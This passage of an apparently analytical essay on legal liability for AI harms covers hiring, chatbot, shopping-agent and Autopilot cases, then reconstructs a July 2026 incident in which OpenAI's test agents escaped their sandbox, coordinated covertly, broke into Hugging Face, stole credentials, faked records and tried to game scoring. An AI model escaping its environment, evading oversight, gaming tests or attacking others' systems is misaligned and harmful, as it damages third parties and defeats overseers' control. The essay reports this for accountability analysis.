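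In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim. In June 2026, she let further claims proceed, including one that the software uses gaps in employment history as a sign of disability (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Lin also held that Workday could be liable under California law to applicants in other states, because it allegedly directed the conduct from its California headquarters. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks only at job qualifications.

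Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that in two filings on 10 November, Workday opposed the proposed class action and asked Judge Lin to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Workday argues that recruiters make the decisions and that each employer chooses which features to switch on. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined.

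This last argument could be a serious problem for the plaintiffs. An applicant sees only a rejection or silence, and can't tell whether software scored her. The records that could settle the question belong to Workday and its customers. The data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include applicants' ages.

Workday adds that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes at the 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because most job applications end in rejection or silence. A better test would compare rejection rates for older and younger applicants before and after each employer turned a feature on.

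### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict product liability applies only to products, and American courts have usually refused to treat ideas as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. Chatbot companies argue that a conversation is more like the text of that book than a faulty machine. Bereaved families reply that the harm came from design faults, such as the lack of a proper age check.

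Megan Garcia sued the companion chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become intensely attached to one of its characters, took his own life. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. She also declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

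Conway's distinction works well for a missing age check but is harder to apply to a chatbot that encourages emotional dependence, because users encounter that part of the design only through the chatbot's words.

Garcia had also sued Google, alleging that it helped develop the model behind the app. Conway let her pursue Google as the maker of a component, which extended the case beyond the company that offered the chatbot to the public. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states. No jury decided whether the app was defective or how much of the harm was due to Google's contribution.

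The suits against OpenAI raise the same question about a company that both develops the model and runs the chatbot. Matthew and Maria Raine sued it in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They had his conversations with ChatGPT and alleged that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. In November 2025, OpenAI denied causing his death. It argued that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms by bypassing its safeguards.

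Both are arguments rather than findings. The flags could matter a good deal, because a company that monitors conversations for signs of danger may later have to explain why it didn't do more when it found them. The argument about terms seems weaker, since a company that expects teenagers to bypass its safeguards can design for that.

Bot Mutiny describes another suit, about a 13-year-old's use of Google's Gemini, in which the family does not have the full conversation. The suit relies on her school's records of activity on her Chromebook, which include Gemini's replies only where she pasted or repeated them. According to the complaint, Google is withholding the rest.

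### Whose permission a shopping agent needs

The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon from inside the user's account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Amazon said it had told Perplexity to stop, that Comet's agent had disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, and that Perplexity had released an update to get around a technical block. It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law, both of which cover access to a computer system without permission.

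Perplexity argued that its users had given permission, and that an assistant acting on a customer's instructions should have the same access as the customer. Amazon argued that because it owns the website, it can decide which companies' software may access it, whatever its customers want.

In March 2026, Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in California, found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet entered accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. She issued a preliminary injunction ordering Perplexity to stop, based partly on a prediction that Amazon would probably win the case. The appeals court temporarily put the order on hold later that month.

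A customer should be able to get help with her own shopping, but she can't waive Amazon's interest in securing its systems. Amazon also has a commercial reason to object, because it earns money from advertisements that an agent would ignore. If Perplexity had made its agent identify itself, that would have resolved the complaint about disguise but not the question of who can deny the agent access.

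Under JPMorgan's terms, anything an agent does with a customer's login counts as the customer's own act. If Chesney's view prevails, a customer could have to pay for an agent's mistakes even though her permission did not entitle the agent to access her account. The accounting firm should therefore get permission from both its clients and their banks.

### A third of the fault for Tesla

The clearest numerical division of responsibility comes from a case about a car crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

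McGee was the user, and Tesla had designed both the car and the software, so the jury didn't have to divide fault along a chain of suppliers. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes two main theories of what was wrong with the design: that Tesla hadn't restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, and that its system for keeping drivers attentive was inadequate. In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible (Carrier Management, 2026).

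The jury put the victims' total compensatory damages at about $129 million. Tesla's 33% share is about $42.6 million, which Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* breaks down as $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. It imposed these on Tesla alone, so Tesla was liable for the full amount.

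According to CBT News, Tesla argues that compensatory damages should be at most $69 million and that the court should reduce or remove the punitive award. One proposed limit on punitive damages is three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. The table shows the effect these changes would have, in millions of dollars.

| Outcome | Total compensatory damages | Tesla's 33% | Punitive damages | Tesla pays |
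|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury's verdict | 129 | 42.6 | 200 | 242.6 |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share | 129 | 42.6 | 127.8 | 170.4 |
| Same cap, lower compensatory damages | 69 | 22.8 | 68.4 | 91.2 |
| Lower compensatory damages, no punitive damages | 69 | 22.8 | 0 | 22.8 |

Each extra percentage point of fault costs Tesla $1.29 million. If the cap on punitive damages applied, each point would also raise that cap by three times that amount, so it could cost Tesla $5.16 million in total.

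Data from the car was important in the case. The plaintiffs presented recovered data at trial, and Tesla challenged how they had extracted it, according to Hoodline (2026). Marquette University Law School, in discussing the punitive award, mentions suggestions at trial that Tesla had deleted crash data. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. In October 2025, the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations.

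The sanction came after the verdict, so it can't have influenced the jury. The jury also didn't have to explain how it reached 33%, so nobody can say how much of that share, if any, was due to the data.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 and said the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending.

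The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, and three other trade groups support Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that McGee had overridden the car's safety features by steering and accelerating, that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that large awards discourage companies from adding safety technology.

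The point about the accelerator is a strong answer to the claim that the car should have braked by itself. It is a weaker answer to the claim that Autopilot shouldn't have been available on that road, because McGee might have watched the road if he had known he was driving unaided. General Motors had already set such limits on a system it had sold since 2017, which worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention. Concern for innovation can also be a reason to hold companies liable, because a company that never pays damages for a poor design has less reason to improve it.

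A similar verdict in the payment case might put 33% of the €200,000 loss on the agent software company (€66,000) and 67% on the accounting firm (€134,000). Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share. If the accounting firm had only €50,000, the client would recover €116,000 and lose €84,000. Under joint and several liability, the client could collect the missing €84,000 from the software company. The rule for what happens when one party can't pay may therefore matter more to the victim than the percentages.

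### Which companies courts have reached

| Case | Company and its role | Legal route | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt | Air Canada, deployer | Negligent misrepresentation | Order to pay, February 2024 |
| Munich ruling | Google, developer and service provider | Liability for its own words | Ruling in June 2026; Google said it would appeal |
| Mobley | Workday, software vendor | Agent of the employers | No finding of fault; hearing in March 2027 |
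| Garcia | Character.AI, service provider; Google, alleged component maker | Product liability | Survived dismissal, then settled in January 2026 |
| Amazon v. Perplexity | Perplexity, maker of the agent | Laws on computer access | Preliminary injunction in March 2026, then put on hold |
| Benavides | Tesla, manufacturer | Product liability | Jury verdict; appeal pending |

In all three cases where a court found a company liable for harm, the company dealt with the public under its own name. Air Canada was liable for its website, Google for its search page and Tesla for its car. Plaintiffs have also tried to hold companies further up the supply chain responsible, through the agency theory in Mobley and the claim against a component maker in Garcia, but neither approach has yet led to a finding of fault. No court in these cases held a company liable merely for hosting somebody else's model,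 or treated the AI itself as the responsible party. The accounting firm's client would therefore have more precedent for suing the firm than for suing anyone else.

### Cases that courts never decide

These cases are not a representative sample of AI harm, partly because most strong claims settle. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla refused the Benavides plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million. If Tesla expected a defeat to cost $243 million, refusing made financial sense only if it put its chance of losing below about 25%, leaving aside legal fees and the effect on other cases. A company that thinks it will probably lose has good reason to settle earlier if the victim agrees. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports another settlement in September. The cases that still go to trial are often those where the two sides disagree about the odds,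 so the share that victims win is a poor measure of how often companies are at fault.

Settlements also keep evidence out of public view. Garcia's case might have established what a supplier of model technology owes to the users of someone else's chatbot, but the parties settled before the court decided that question.

Arbitration clauses keep other disputes out of court by sending a customer's claim to a private arbitrator, whose decision often stays confidential. Bot Mutiny reports that a federal judge refused to enforce such a clause in a case about subscriptions to xAI's chatbot Grok because the notice of the terms on the sign-up page wasn't conspicuous enough. A company can fix that by redesigning the page. Such clauses mostly affect customers, so the accounting firm might have to arbitrate against the software company, while the firm's client, who never accepted the terms, could still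 go to court.

Many victims never learn that an AI system was involved. According to court filings cited by Sellers, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday's software. The age claim was joined by 15,000 people, or one for roughly every 73,000 rejections. This ratio suggests how unusual Mobley was in noticing a pattern and finding lawyers to pursue it. It doesn't measure harm, because many people sent several applications, the group covers only age discrimination, and many of the rejections may have involved no AI. Public authorities can bring cases that no single victim would, as California has done against OpenAI, but they also have to learn of the harm first.

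Small losses are the least likely to reach a court. The accounting firm's client would notice a missing €200,000. If the agent instead overpaid 70,000 invoices by €3 each, the firm's clients would lose €210,000 in total, and probably none of them would sue.

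## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Both companies have published detailed accounts, and outside researchers have read the agents' own records, so the public evidence about what the agents did is unusually good. Much less public evidence explains why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after several warnings, which matters more for deciding who was at fault.

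### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent worked on an isolated computer without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full abilities. The agents could install software only through Artifactory, a program made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own servers.

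Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report of 26 August that none of its models had ever solved 198 of them. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They left each other messages through the package service and used it, by exploiting previously unknown flaws, to reach the internet. There they found login credentials that users of Hugging Face and other services had left exposed. They used these credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems to get into its servers, where they collected more credentials and copied private data and four private code repositories. According to KQED, the models had been told to hack, but not to leave the environment they were working in.

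The break-in didn't help the agents cheat. Most of them already had the correct answer, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report. They carried on because they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring program would also check how they had found the answer.

### Who knew what, and when

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
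|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message asking other agents for help | – |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service | Around this time, a team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the package service | A security alert led on-call staff to the ExploitGym agents; they advised that the test did not need to stop |
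| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI discovered the takeover, rebuilt the service and told JFrog about the flaw |
| 7 July | – | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again by a new route | – |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| 16 July | – | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose model was behind it |
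| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research network | A new security alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | – | OpenAI connected the two incidents, told Hugging Face and then the public |

The on-call staff on 27 June had at least worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board and to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted their decision to let the test run. The intrusion at Hugging Face began two weeks later.

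The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then OpenAI knew that agents had taken over the package service. It had blocked the route they used, but they found another within about a day. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Yet one team had seen it in May, and the on-call staff had identified it in June. This is the problem of many hands inside a single company, where each group apparently had some of the information and nobody combined it.

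OpenAI's two accounts of 26 August also differ by one word. In the technical report, OpenAI writes that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while in the summary it writes that they "should have". The difference might matter to a court deciding whether OpenAI was negligent, because "should have" comes much closer to admitting a lack of care.

The accounts of how OpenAI detected the problem differ more substantially. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the agents' break-in at Hugging Face and then said that its security team had discovered "this anomalous activity internally". According to the technical report, the alert of 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI then saw no connection with Hugging Face, where the intrusion had ended six days earlier. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files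 and contacted the company, which had already cancelled two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI therefore detected the attack on its own network without outside help, but needed Hugging Face's help to learn whom else its agents had attacked.

The sources also disagree, by a day, about when the companies first spoke. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists OpenAI's first contact under 16 July, while the technical report dates it to 17 July. OpenAI got in touch as a customer worried about its own data. The Decoder reports that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its models were responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Counting from the unauthorised internet access on 26 May, that realisation took nearly eight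 weeks.

### What each party could have prevented

OpenAI trained the models, ran them, chose their task and decided which safeguards to switch off. It was developer, host and deployer at once, whereas in the payment case four companies share the roles in the value chain. OpenAI therefore can't argue that a customer misused its product.

OpenAI also had precautions that it didn't use. It monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In an experiment after the incident, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI produced both figures in hindsight, and the second makes its commercial products look good. Still, they suggest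 that effective precautions were available.

OpenAI can reasonably reply that a test of hacking ability requires a model that will try to hack. That justifies switching off the filters that block hacking, but not leaving out the monitoring, because reading the agents' reasoning doesn't make them worse at the test.

The other parties had less control or less warning:

- **JFrog** supplied software with serious flaws. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, points to release notes that list eight vulnerabilities. JFrog could have found them earlier, but it could hardly fix a flaw before somebody reported it. The message board is a weaker complaint against it, because the software was apparently never designed to hide users' activity from each other, and it was OpenAI that let all the agents share it.
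- **Hugging Face** was the victim, but its servers handled uploaded datasets in an unsafe way. A company that processes strangers' files should expect some to be malicious. In Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company says it has fixed the weaknesses and that serious alerts now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The agents broke in over a weekend, so the earlier arrangement may have cost it some time.
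- **Users** had left credentials where anyone could find them. One agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a single public dataset. A customer of the cloud company Modal had also put an application online without requiring a login, and the agents used it as a base. These users were careless, but they had no reason to expect this particular consequence.
- **The agents** often recognised that they were doing something wrong. One reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but continued, while a few refused to take part.

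The agents' awareness is mainly evidence about how OpenAI trained them. OpenAI found that they had increasingly probed their surroundings during training, and that the training had sometimes rewarded them for it. OpenAI has since shut down the research model that drove most of the attack, which protects other companies but doesn't compensate anyone.

Foresight and control distinguish the parties on this list much better than causation alone, which would implicate nearly all of them. The agents found a new route soon after OpenAI closed the old one, so fixing any single flaw might not have stopped them. Stopping the tests almost certainly would have, and only OpenAI could do that. OpenAI was also the only party that had received the warnings. Most of the responsibility therefore seems to belong to OpenAI, although no court has yet said so.

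After the incident, OpenAI changed its default response to the most severe alerts. Staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, whereas on 27 June they apparently needed a reason to stop the test.

### Rules for products and an internal test

The research model was never meant for release, and much of the law on AI harm is about things companies sell or offer to the public. Product liability requires a product on the market, and the EU's AI Act largely excludes testing before release. California's SB 53 covers some internal risks, but it counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, so breaking into another company's servers doesn't qualify.

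A new federal proposal has a similar gap. Members of Congress Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the incident as an example of the danger. But as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out, the bill would require developers to report a loss of control only if it happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and ExploitGym was a structured test. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face's disclosure, which may explain the mismatch.

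There is good reason to treat tests leniently, because developers need to provoke dangerous behaviour to find it and might test less if every bad result led to an official report. But this reason covers only what happens inside the test. A better rule would exempt the test itself and apply once the test affects somebody outside it.

General laws apply whether or not a model is for sale. In California, for example, AB 316 would stop OpenAI from using the agents' autonomy as a defense in court. A criminal case would be harder to make. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the case to the Morris worm, a student's experiment that spread across the early internet in 1988. A commenter replies that prosecutors could prove Morris's intent, while OpenAI's conduct looks more like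 recklessness. This distinction seems right, because Morris deliberately released a program onto other people's computers, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to leave the test.

### Three investigations

Hugging Face could investigate only from the victim's side. Its later timeline, which Schneier quotes, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Investigators recovered many of the agents' logs from the outside computer the agents had used as a base, and matched them with Hugging Face's own logs. They first tried commercial AI models for the analysis, but the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead.

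This work established in detail what the agents had done to Hugging Face, but it didn't identify the company behind them. In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face said it still didn't know which model was involved. If OpenAI had never made the connection, or had kept quiet about it, Hugging Face might have had nobody to hold responsible.

OpenAI's technical report describes much of what Hugging Face couldn't see, including the warnings in May and June. The security firm CrowdStrike checked key findings, although it was working for OpenAI's lawyers. The report is valuable partly because it contains facts that damage OpenAI. But it is still a company's account of its own conduct, and it explains little about why on-call staff let the test continue.

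The third investigation was more independent. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra are from METR, and Greenblatt is from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

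Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and concluded that the agents mostly wanted to find out how the scoring worked. This disagreement hardly affects OpenAI's responsibility, but it shows how a log of actions can leave their purpose unclear.

The evidence also had some serious weaknesses:

- At least 96 transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done. All the fakes that the researchers found were small experiments, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.
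- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the system that stored it. The researchers think that agents probably didn't alter the messages, but couldn't exclude it.
- There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made several errors that they didn't notice for some time.

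OpenAI set the period under investigation and could redact non-public information. The researchers took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They admit that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders, but they stand by their conclusions. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scales, the review would score at most 1 out of 3 because OpenAI held the records. It was shorter than the most limited audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, although the researchers saw far more of the models' reasoning than such an audit might provide.

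The most important limitation is that the researchers' scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident. They therefore didn't assess whether it was reasonable to continue on 27 June or to resume on 7 July, and the public relies mainly on OpenAI's account of what happened on those dates.

The three investigations leave little doubt that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Two companies with separate records found the same stolen credentials and the same outside storage account. It is also clear which models took part and roughly when. Nobody has publicly established who made the decision on 27 June, whether that person knew about the events in May, or who approved the restart. Nobody has published an estimate of what the intrusion cost Hugging Face.

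### The states' demands and California's lawsuit

State authorities have the power to find out more. On 3 August, a coalition of 15 attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter demanding transparency, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) quotes their instruction to keep everything "relating in any way to the July 2026 intrusion of Hugging Face". The letter alleges that OpenAI may have broken state and federal law, including consumer protection law.

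The wording is broad enough to cover staff messages from 27 June as well as the agents' logs. Those messages could be the best evidence of what people at OpenAI knew, and a company could easily delete them in the ordinary course of business. According to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the states also demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that led to the hack. OpenAI replied that it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would give the authorities a technical report. Later in August, Alabama issued a subpoena.

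California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta calls OpenAI a public nuisance, the legal term for something that unreasonably interferes with the public's rights. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from those that were allegedly risky.

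A public nuisance claim partly suits this incident because the state can act on the public's behalf without first showing how much money Hugging Face lost. Hugging Face itself may not want to sue, since OpenAI is a customer and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. But the state will have to show that a danger from internal tests interferes with the public's rights, even though the known victims are mostly companies and their users.

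*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports the state's argument that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. AB 316 leaves the question of foreseeability open. The alerts of June and July are strong evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen more trouble inside its own network. They pointed less clearly to an attack on another company, although the unauthorised internet access in May was a warning of that too. The new 30-minute rule will probably help Bonta less, because California courts generally don't accept later improvements as proof of earlier negligence.

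OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. The first point could help OpenAI if it can show that its precautions were as good as other labs'. But it also weakens any claim that OpenAI was surprised, because the company could have prepared for a danger that every major lab has identified.
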